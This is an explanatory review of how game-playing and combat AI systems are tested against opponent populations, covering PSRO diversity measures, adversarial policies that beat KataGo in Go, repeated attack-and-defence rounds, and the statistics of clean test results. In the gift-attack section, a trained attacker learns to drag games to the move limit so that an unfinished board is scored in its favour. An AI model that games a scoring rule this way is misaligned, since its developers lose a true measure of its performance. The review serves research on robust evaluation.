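According to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), most modifications to how PSRO trains new policies add a diversity measure. Many of these measures reward a new policy for enlarging the gamescape, the set of score rows that a population can produce by mixing its members. Yao and colleagues proved that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability.

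Population exploitability measures how far two populations, one for each side, are from perfect play. Let U be the average score that player 1 can guarantee when it can use any policy but player 2 can only mix policies from its own population. Let L be the average score that player 1 can guarantee when it can only mix policies from its own population but player 2 can use any policy. Population exploitability is (U − L)/2. It is zero if both populations can produce an equilibrium policy by mixing, and adding a policy to either population cannot raise it.

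The counterexample in the proof is rock-paper-scissors, except that player 1 also has an improved version of each throw. An improved throw scores the same as the ordinary one, except that it beats an ordinary throw of the same kind instead of tying. Player 1's population contains scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and there are two candidates to add.

| Player 1's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
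|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Improved rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Improved paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: improved scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half improved rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Player 2's population contains rock, paper and an even mix of the two, but no policy that plays scissors, so the last column is missing from the payoff matrix. Without that column, improved scissors looks like a copy of scissors. The half-rock mixture has scores that no mix of the existing policies can produce, so a measure based on the gamescape would favour it.

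With the original three policies, player 1 can guarantee 0.2 points a round by playing scissors 40% of the time, improved rock 40% and improved paper 20%. Adding improved scissors raises this guarantee to a third of a point. Adding the half-rock mixture instead leaves it at 0.2, because improved rock does at least as well as the mixture against every throw. U is 1 in all cases, since improved paper beats both rock and paper. Population exploitability therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.33 when improved scissors, the apparent duplicate, is added, but stays at 0.40 when the half-rock mixture, the apparent novelty, is added.

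A tester could make the same mistake. Suppose the system under test throws paper and scissors equally often. Improved scissors beats it every round, while the best of the original three opponents averages 0.5 points. A tester who had discarded improved scissors as a duplicate would have an adequacy gap of 0.5 points, and adding the half-rock mixture would not narrow the gap against this or any other system.

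Measuring diversity from scores can also make a useless opponent look valuable. Suppose one opponent wins 60% of engagements against reference system A and 40% against B, and a second wins 40% against A and 60% against B. A third loses every engagement to both, perhaps because it flies into the ground. Its scores of (0, 0) extend the gamescape from a line to a triangle, and its convex-hull enlargement is 0.5, but the highest score against each reference system is still 60%. Adding this opponent leaves expected cardinality unchanged if a loss counts as 0, but raises it from 0.14 to 0.80 if a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1.

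### Measuring the distance between policies

To fix this problem, Yao and colleagues compare the policies themselves instead of their scores. They define a population's policy hull as the set of all policies it can produce by mixing its members, and they reward a new policy for its distance from the nearest policy in the hull. In the example, improved scissors lies outside the hull even though its recorded scores match those of scissors.

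In a game with many moves, the distance depends on how differently two policies act in the same situations. Suppose the new policy attacks half the time in some situation and the nearest existing one attacks 90% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is then 0.51. It would be 0 if both attacked half the time. The method averages this divergence over the situations the new policy reaches. Training maximizes the new policy's score against the current opponents plus a weight times the distance.

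As long as population exploitability is above zero, a policy that maximizes this combined objective lies outside the hull. If training can no longer enlarge the hull, the population must contain an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues add that each enlargement reduces population exploitability, but the inequality they prove also allows it to stay the same. In their own example, adding the half-rock mixture enlarges the hull but leaves population exploitability unchanged.

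The guarantee assumes that training finds the best possible policy each time, which reinforcement learning rarely does in a large game. Finding the nearest policy in the hull also takes a lot of computation, so the method samples some policies from the hull and uses the nearest one. The best weight on distance differs between games, and there is no rule for choosing it. Still, in a version of the bidding card game Goofspiel, the resulting agent won about 62% of its games against agents from three other versions of PSRO.

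Huang (2024) points out in *Conflux-PSRO* that rewarding distance pulls each new policy away from the highest-scoring response, so the population can end up varied but weak. Zhang and colleagues estimate population exploitability directly, and their method got lower values than Yao and colleagues' method with the same budget. When they added a diversity reward, it helped most in Leduc poker, and the gains in other games were small or inconsistent.

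Another drawback for a tester is that the distance between policies, like most behavioural measures, counts differences that don't affect the result.

### A population that is hard to beat can be a poor test

Nobody can exploit a player that throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, but playing against it reveals nothing about the system under test. The table compares this player with two other populations when the system always throws rock.

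| Test population | Population exploitability | Highest score against "always rock" | Average score against "always rock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player that throws each shape a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Always paper" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The trio exposes the weakness only if the tester looks at each opponent's score separately. On average the trio scores zero, the same as the player that reveals nothing. In a larger test, if one opponent out of 50 wins 90% of its engagements and the rest win 2%, the average win rate is under 4%. Test reports therefore have to give the result for every opponent, not just a pooled win rate.

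### Strong agents that trained opponents still beat

Legends of Code and Magic is a two-player card game designed for AI research, in which players build decks from randomly generated cards and then battle. An agent called ByteRL won the game's 2022 competition by a large margin. In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) trained a neural network to play against it in the battle phase only. The network first learned to imitate ByteRL's moves from 110,000 recorded games, after which it won 42% of games against ByteRL. They then improved it by reinforcement learning against the frozen ByteRL. The network won 90.4% of games when there were 32 fixed card pools to draw decks from, but 54.2% when there were 1,024.

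The drop doesn't necessarily mean that ByteRL is safer with more pools. An attacker that keeps meeting the same few pools can learn which cards to expect, and the training limit was the same regardless of the number of pools.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, repeated the attack with 32 pools and won 90.1% of games against ByteRL. Rubin then ran the attack against an agent that looks ahead during play. Before each turn, this agent samples cards the other player might hold, tries several plans and picks the one that does best on average. One version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two looked evenly matched. But the trained attacker won only 61.9% of games against the agent that looks ahead, 28 percentage points less than against ByteRL.

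The comparison is slightly inexact because the agent sampled more possible hands in the head-to-head games than under attack, but under attack it knew which cards were in the opponent's deck. Each defender also faced only one training run. Even so, 28 points is a large difference between two agents that would look equal from their head-to-head results. The difference comes from looking ahead, not from practice against more varied opponents, so the result is a reason for caution about head-to-head scores but not evidence for or against variety.

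In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing training opponents in the video game Street Fighter II, with the same character on both sides of the screen and separate agents for the left and right. They took the highest-rated agent from each training method, froze it, and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives left-side and right-side results, with the exploiters' figures averaged over three runs.

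| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Highest Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning against the current opponent | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one side learning more slowly | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
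| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

PSRO and the league produced agents with much higher Elo ratings, though the league also used about 14 times as much training as independent learning. By the usual Elo formula, the league's left-side agent should beat the independently trained right-side agent in about 95% of matches. Yet exploiters beat them almost equally often, in 94% and 91% of matches. Nearly all the agents in the table did at least slightly better than one trained only against the game's built-in opponent, which lost 99% of its matches to exploiters. The five differ by only a few percentage points, and fictitious self-play, which also trains against a population, did worst.

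People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment, although there are no win counts. The game's hardest built-in scripted opponent had a higher rating than most of the learned agents, so scripted opponents are still worth using in tests when learned ones are available.

### Drones, and a card game where variety did not help

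Some of the best evidence that variety helps in training comes from drone racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a racing drone against its own past versions three-quarters of the time and against a league of 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Four of the 20 had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones. The other 16 were saved versions of four drones that had trained together, each with its own policy.

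The team then simulated 64,000 four-drone races with drones from five training methods. The league-trained drones completed more of the course than any others. Drones that had trained only against their own past versions completed about 80% of it and were slightly slower, averaging 5.06 seconds a lap against the league-trained drones' 4.96. The mixed field somewhat favoured the league-trained drones because it included solo-trained and jointly trained drones, two kinds they had practised against.

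In separate races between up to eight identical copies of a policy, the league-trained policies crashed 23.3% of the time on average and the solo-trained ones 78.0%. Much of that difference is unsurprising, because solo-trained drones cannot see one another and all take the same line into the first gate. The jointly trained drones are more informative, because they avoided one another almost perfectly when racing their training partners but completed only about 60% of the course against copies of themselves. Testing them only against their training partners would have missed this weakness.

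None of the other drones had trained to make the league's drone crash or lose, so the races show only how safely it flies among ordinary competitors. Its exploitability could still be high.

*AgilePE* compares three methods for training a pursuer drone to keep an evader drone in view and the evader to avoid it. Under each method, the drones trained against either only the latest version of their opponent, all past versions equally, or past versions with the difficult ones chosen more often. Each role had the same amount of training under every method, and each method was run twice. The score is the share of time the evader spends in the pursuer's view, so a lower score is better for the evader.

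A scripted pursuer kept the evaders in view 12.3% of the time if they had trained against only the latest pursuer, 6.1% if they had trained against all past versions equally, and 5.3% if they had trained against past versions with the difficult ones coming up more often. Training against only the latest pursuer was clearly the worst method by this test, but it produced the best evaders on average against the learned pursuers. Two runs are too few to settle which method is best, but a tester with only the scripted pursuer would have ranked the methods very differently from one with the learned pursuers.

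In the same experiments, one unfamiliar opponent revealed a weakness. At the end of two runs of training against the latest version, the pursuers kept their current training partners in view 91% and 79% of the time. Against an evader saved about a third of the way through the same run, they did so only 54% and 43% of the time. They had scored 73% and 71% against that evader earlier, so they had partly lost the ability to follow it. Adding a few old versions to a test population takes almost no extra effort.

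In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026), an agent trained against a more varied set of opponents, its own past versions, did slightly worse than one trained against copies of its current self. Big 2 is a four-player game in which each player tries to get rid of all their cards first. In 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted opponent called "Smart", where an equal player would win 25%, the agent trained against its current self won 43.5% and the one trained against its past versions won 40.6%. A third agent, trained only against Smart, won 37.8%.

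The 2.9-point gap between training against current and past versions could easily be due to chance. But agents trained against past versions also did worse against the two weaker scripted opponents, and again when Patwa repeated the comparison with another learning algorithm, though there was only one training run for each combination. Patwa's explanation is that these agents use part of a short training run practising against mistakes they have already learned to punish. Nobody trained exploiters against the Big 2 agents, so training against past versions may still have made them harder to exploit.

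The racing league included drones trained by other methods, while the Big 2 pool contained only earlier versions of the learner, most of them presumably weaker. This may explain the difference in results as much as the difference between the games does.

### What software testers learned about coverage

Software engineers have long argued about whether tests that cover more of a program find more of its faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each set detected. Sets with higher coverage detected more faults, partly because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was low to moderate. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria,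 and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that this way of controlling for size is unrealistic.

Opponent populations raise the same problem, because a varied population often has more members. Forty opponents have more chances than twenty to find a weakness, even if nobody chose them for variety. A fair comparison would use populations that take the same amount of compute to train and run. Anne and colleagues did compare sets of equal size in the tournaments described earlier. Opponents picked for varied results exposed more weaknesses than opponents picked at random, but opponents picked for varied behaviour did not.

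Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line of code it never runs, and opponents that never approach from below cannot reveal that a system fails to detect them there. High coverage does not guarantee that such weaknesses will be found, because a test can run the faulty line with inputs that don't trigger the fault, and an opponent can approach from below too clumsily to do any damage.

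### Variety in training and in testing

The evidence supports adding training opponents that behave like those the system is likely to meet, as long as the training budget is large enough for the system to learn from them. But a system trained against varied opponents may still be easy to exploit. In the fighting game, a league with three kinds of agents produced an agent that lost 94% of its matches to an exploiter.

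Nobody appears to have tested whether a population of varied opponents finds more of a frozen combat system's weaknesses than a population of similar opponents that uses the same resources. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could freeze several systems, run both populations against each, and then train exploiters to estimate how much each population missed.

Varied opponents may be most useful as starting points for that training. Haluška and Schmid's attacker won 54.2% of games on 1,024 card pools when it started from an imitation of ByteRL, but 41.8% when it started from scratch. In Big 2, the agent trained only against Smart did worse against Smart than the agent trained through self-play, perhaps because a single predictable opponent leads the learner into too few situations. An opponent trained from scratch against only the frozen system could have the same problem.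 Testers can reduce that risk by training several opponents, each starting from a different member of the population, and keeping the most successful one.

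## What happened when Go programs were hardened against known attacks

The board game Go offers the most detailed public case of a system that passed its known tests and then failed new ones. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs are far stronger than any human, yet researchers have repeatedly trained otherwise weak programs that beat one of them.

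### KataGo and the cyclic attack

KataGo is an open-source Go program created by David Wu. It learned by self-play, and volunteers help to train it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each of which adds about one position. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), 64 visits per move were enough to make the December 2023 version stronger than any human on record.

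Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they had no access to its weights. They used these outputs to predict KataGo's replies during their own search. As the attackers improved, they trained against stronger versions of KataGo.

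The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new attacker against the patched program.

The new attacker found a completely different exploit, called the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but fails to, and many moves after losing it, KataGo still rates its position as winning.

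The cyclic attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used 10 million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, so a tester who picked opponents by general strength would not have chosen it.

The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu points out that editing the board to break the ring corrects KataGo's misjudgement in many positions, even if the inner group remains surrounded.

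### Training on attack positions

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions based on the cyclic attack. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, and Tseng and colleagues report that the defended program eventually never lost to it.

They then resumed training the attacker, this time against the defended program, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. KataGo was presumably searching relatively little in those games, because their attackers won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits and 75% against the May 2024 version.

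Between those two versions, Wu had added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training. The attacker that had won 65% of its games now won only 3%. Tseng and colleagues needed another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip) to train the attacker that won 75%, which used a larger, more oblong ring. That attacker also built on almost 3,400 GPU-days of earlier attack training. KataGo's training had taken about 41,500 GPU-days.

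If a tester had evaluated the May 2024 version only against the attackers that had beaten the December version, the found case at 4,096 visits would have been about 3%. The worst case was at least 75%, so the adequacy gap would have been at least 72 percentage points.

### The gift attack

One of the attackers that beat the December 2023 version exploited Go's ban on moves that recreate an earlier board position, rather than using a ring. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one in return. That capture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives.

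This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started that training from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker, saved before it discovered the cyclic attack. This starting point doesn't guarantee a new strategy, since another attacker trained from it ended up using rings.

At one stage of the run, the attacker dragged out 59% of its games to the move limit, at which point the software scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues feared that the attacker was learning to stop in positions that it would lose if play continued. They first counted these games as losses and then as worse than losses, which ended the stalling. Testers of a combat system would need a similar rule for engagements that run out of time.

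### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. Starting with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, they repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender further, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker further until it wins most games or reaches a limit on compute.

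With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The final defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against.

The ninth attacker, which no defender trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers outside the sequence, without access to the intermediate defenders. One used less than 5% of the defender's training compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other used 9% and won 91%.

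The attackers used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the defender's 512, but this explains little of their success. The two outside attackers and the gift attacker still won between 55% and 91% of games with only 64 visits.

The nine rounds also made the program slightly worse at ordinary Go. When both sides had 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games, a higher win rate than the ninth attacker's. A test population of only attackers would not have revealed this loss.

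### Nine attackers with one idea

All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. The two outside attackers also used rings. Each of the nine started from its predecessor, which probably helps explain why none found anything like the gift attack.

The defenders did not generalize well from one ring to the next, although the variations are minor to a human player, and someone who can defend against one can probably defend against them all. This is a problem for the coverage view, because a tester who sorted opponents by tactic would have marked "cyclic attack" as covered after the first round. Sorting them by the size and position of the ring would have shown more variety, but would have had no category for the gift attack.

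The defenders were improving against this line of attackers, but much less against attackers from outside it. Playing the nine attackers against one another's defenders would not have revealed this either, because new attackers generally beat old defenders and new defenders beat old attackers, which looks like steady progress on both sides.

An attacker trained against one line of programs can still be useful for testing another. The ninth attacker won 36% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that version, which came from Wu's separate training programme. Adding attackers built for other systems to a test takes little extra effort.

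### Attack runs that stalled

The ninth attacker beat every defender in the sequence, even when the defenders searched heavily. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers had done poorly against their defenders once those defenders had 16 or more visits, so someone who saw only these earlier results might have wrongly concluded that those three defenders were especially robust.

Tseng and colleagues think that the three weaker attackers got stuck refining the first tactic that partly worked. The sixth and eighth also trained for only about 300 GPU-days each, compared with about 1,000 for the ninth. The fifth trained for 862 GPU-days but never progressed beyond a defender with 32 visits. Successful attacks on these three defenders may have taken longer to find, but the defenders were not safe.

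The attacker's success also depended on its training schedule. The fourth attacker barely improved when it moved straight to a defender with 64 visits, winning about 3% of games. After Tseng and colleagues restarted it against the same defender with only 4 visits, it improved enough to face the defender with 256 visits.

A flat learning curve can also be misleading. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched heavily.

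### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. The cyclic attack also worked on several other Go programs that used convolutional networks. A transformer, by contrast, can compare distant parts of the board directly.

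Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it plays at a superhuman level with 65,536 visits. Without further training, the original cyclic attacker still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When Tseng and colleagues swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Since a transformer makes this error, convolution is unlikely to be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the program plays only against an opponent that evaluates positions the same way.

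The attack on the transformer took 409 GPU-days of extra training, compared with 563 for the whole transformer program, and it started from an attacker that had already used more than 2,200. The attack shows that the new network did not remove the weakness, but it does not show that the weakness is easy to find from scratch.

### What the defences did achieve

The defences made attacks require more compute, and searching more usually helped the defender. The table gives the attackers' win rates reported by Tseng and colleagues. The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

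| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's compute, as a share of defender's | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
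| Final defender after nine rounds | First outside attacker | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Second outside attacker | 9% | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The two outside attackers almost stopped winning when the defender searched eight times as much. Neither improved much with further training, so the final defender had gained some protection. The gift attack also weakened sharply above about 1,000 visits, because its damage appears within a few moves, where a modest search can find it. In a cyclic attack, the capture can come many moves after the decisive mistake, so the defender has to search much further ahead.

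Search is a less practical defence for a system with little time to decide. A Go program can spend a minute on a move, but Lockheed Martin's air-combat agent chose between its flying policies ten times a second. An accreditation test would have to give the system the same time and hardware it has in service, since the same defender lost 81% of games to one attacker at one search setting and 4% at another.

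Learning to stop a known attack also took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of producing varied attackers would help. They also suggest population methods such as PSRO, but did not test any.

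Some attacks also became less varied. The attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version formed nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because few other shapes still worked. A Go expert on the research team needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack by hand.

### Where Go programs stand in 2026

Later work has not shown that any Go program withstands new attackers. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. The original cyclic attacker won 70% of games against their purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from human games, and each played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring.

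The mixed network handles rings much better, but Ju and colleagues tested it only against the old attacker and did not train a new one against it. KataGo had already reduced the same attacker's win rate to zero before new attackers beat KataGo.

KataGo has since begun switching to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than its old ones. According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the main training run began the switch in late August. In an interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains that volunteers still look for positions KataGo misjudges so that it can train on them.

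Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2026 networks against freshly trained attackers, so their exploitability is unknown. Tseng and colleagues' transformer result is a reason not to assume the new design solves the problem, though their network was much weaker than KataGo's and had far less training. The ratings on KataGo's site don't measure exploitability, because they come from about 2.1 million games played only between KataGo networks.

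## How many opponents and how much search are enough

The stalled Go attacks showed that testers who stop searching too early can pass a program that is easy to beat. The three views lead to different rules for when to stop. Supporters of threat-based testing can stop at the end of the validated list. Those who hold the coverage view would stop once the population is large and varied enough, and those who prefer fresh opponents would stop once enough searches have failed.

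### Population size and the spinning top

A game with many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, should need a larger population than a game with few. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the strategies in most games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. At the bottom are a few strategies that lose to everything. In the middle, many strategies counter one another. Near the top, skill matters more than style, so there are fewer cycles.

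In the simplest version, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose a developer keeps a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats all the current ones. In a layer made up of rock, paper and scissors, a population of one can cycle through the three forever. No throw beats all three, so once the population holds all of them, the next opponent must come from a higher layer. In general, a population at least as large as the largest layer guarantees progress.

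Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on samples of about 1,000 programs for each of several small board games. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same programs, but almost all populations above a critical size reached the strongest programs.

For a large game, calculating the critical size requires tracing the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game instead. The widest layer may also be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their construction uses strategies that are legal but that nobody would play. Each player fills its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table agreed in advance, and the player listed as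 the loser resigns.

The hypothesis also fails for some games. In Blotto, the resource-allocation game, the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing with skill, because a strong player must be unpredictable about where its forces go. Dividing drones among several targets is more like Blotto than chess, so a test of that task might need more opponents at high skill than at low skill.

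Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning-top shape in records of over a billion online games between people. They sorted players into rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. Cycles were most common at ratings of 1,300 to 1,700, and training in their simplified model succeeded with populations of 50 or more. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in records of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

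The figure of 50 is not the number of chess styles, because each band mixes many people who play differently. The method may also exaggerate the spinning-top shape. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score predicted from the ratings, and predicted scores cannot form cycles. Few people have very high or very low ratings, so these filled-in scores may partly explain why the top narrows at both ends.

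The Go attacks are hard to reconcile with a strictly layered game. The cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so all three would have to share a layer, which would put a superhuman program alongside amateurs. A tester therefore can't assume that a small set of strong opponents is enough. Even in a layered game, the critical size applies to training, where each new opponent has to improve on the last, not to finding weaknesses in a frozen system.

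### What a random sample of opponents guarantees

A theorem about zero-sum games gives a specific number of opponents. If the system could be any one of n policies and its score is always between 0 and 1, then some set of ln(n)/(2ε²) opponents holds every policy to an average score of at most the game value plus ε. Lipton and Young proved this in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, and Althöfer found it independently. For a million policies and an ε of 0.05, the formula gives 13.82/0.005, or about 2,764 opponents.

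The proof is short:

1. Draw k opponents at random from the enemy's optimal mixture. No system policy can average more than the game value against the full mixture.
2. For any one policy, the chance that a lucky draw raises its average by ε or more is at most exp(−2kε²).
3. Once k exceeds ln(n)/(2ε²), that chance is below 1/n, so the expected number of lucky policies is below one.
4. The number of lucky policies is a whole number, so at least one possible draw has none.

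This shows that a good set exists, but a particular draw may not be good. By the same reasoning, a random draw of about 3,363 opponents has a 95% chance of being good. A million policies is also very few. A policy stored in a million bits, which is tiny for a neural network, is one of 2^1,000,000 possibilities, and for that many the formula gives about 139 million opponents. Testers would also need to know the enemy's optimal mixture, which means solving the game first.

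Even then, the theorem limits only how well a system can appear to do on average and does not guarantee that the test will detect any particular flaw. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the sample would be close to an even mix of throws, and "always rock" scores as well against that mix as perfect play does.

Lipton and Young also prove a version in which only the most successful opponent counts. If the game value is 0.5, a suitable set of 145 opponents ensures that each of a million policies scores at most 0.55 against at least one of them. A system could still score 0.5 against that opponent and 0 against one outside the set.

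### A flaw that only one sequence of moves triggers

Suppose a system fails only if its opponent makes one particular sequence of ten moves, with five options for each move. There are 5¹⁰ possible sequences, so a random one has a one in 9.8 million chance of causing the failure. If 2,764 opponents each try one random sequence, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.03%. Testers would need about 29 million tries for a 95% chance. Drawing from the optimal mixture might be even worse, because a sequence that works only against this system may not be part of optimal play.

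A learning opponent can succeed with far less search if it gets some sign of progress. If its score rises after each correct move, it needs at most five tries per move, or 50 in all. If the score changes only at the end, it has to find the whole sequence by luck, which may be why Timbers and colleagues' exploiter failed against the later versions of their chess program. The amount of search needed therefore depends partly on how the testers reward the opponent.

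### How many rounds double oracle can take

Developers who build a population with double oracle or PSRO also have to decide when to stop. Yao and colleagues prove that in any finite game, PSRO's population exploitability reaches zero after a finite number of rounds, but they give no rate. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description.

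In one example, two players each pick a number, and the larger number wins. A win is worth one point, or two if the winning number is exactly one higher than the other. Perfect play is to pick the highest number allowed. But if the highest number in the population is 57, the best response is at most 58, because any higher number would win without the bonus. The highest number in the population therefore rises by at most one per round.

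If the players enter their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game has only a few dozen states but allows about a million numbers. From a random start, double oracle takes at least 350,000 rounds on average. Until the population reaches the highest number, the next number up beats every policy in it every time, so the population is still completely beatable after hundreds of thousands of rounds.

This result is a worst case. Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in very large games. Some of their other examples also assume that the algorithm makes the least helpful choice whenever several are equally good. Finding a weakness in one frozen system is easier still, because a single best response is enough. But the result means that a developer can't certify a population just by reporting how many rounds it took to build.

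### What a clean result shows

Suppose testers draw 300 opponents independently from some source and play each once, and the system never loses. If its true loss rate against that source were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 opponents and no losses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models, where 299 trials without a failure are enough to support the 1% claim.

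The 1% figure applies only to opponents drawn from the same source, not to an opponent that searches for a weakness. The opponents also have to be drawn independently. 300 saved versions of one opponent from a single training run don't meet this condition, because they share most of their training.

Too few engagements can make even the sign of a result unreliable. *UC-PSRO* (2026), a study of planning for drone swarms, compares the exploitability of two policies over 20 episodes each. The estimates are −0.39 ± 1.08 and 0.24 ± 0.31, so neither is clearly different from zero or from the other. The study withdraws a tenfold difference found in an earlier version of the experiment, because a badly designed reward had led both policies to avoid the mission. The earlier measurement therefore revealed little about how well either policy would carry out the mission.

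### What a failed search shows

When testers train fresh opponents, each trial is a full training run. A run that finds no exploit is stronger evidence that none exists if such runs usually find the exploits that do exist. The table assumes that the runs are independent.

| Chance that one run finds an existing exploit | Chance that eight runs all miss it | Runs needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5% |
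|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 30% | 6% | 9 |
| 60% | 0.07% | 4 |

The probability that the system has an exploit depends on both the 6% in the third row and how common exploits are. If half of all such systems have one, the probability after eight failures is about 5%, and if 90% do, it is about 34%. Researchers have found exploits in most of the strong game-playing agents described so far, so the 90% assumption seems more realistic.

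Runs with the same starting point and settings may also fail together. In an extreme case, runs always find the exploit under 30% of possible settings and never find it under the other 70%. If settings are chosen at random and shared by eight runs, the chance that all eight fail is 70%, the same as for a single run.

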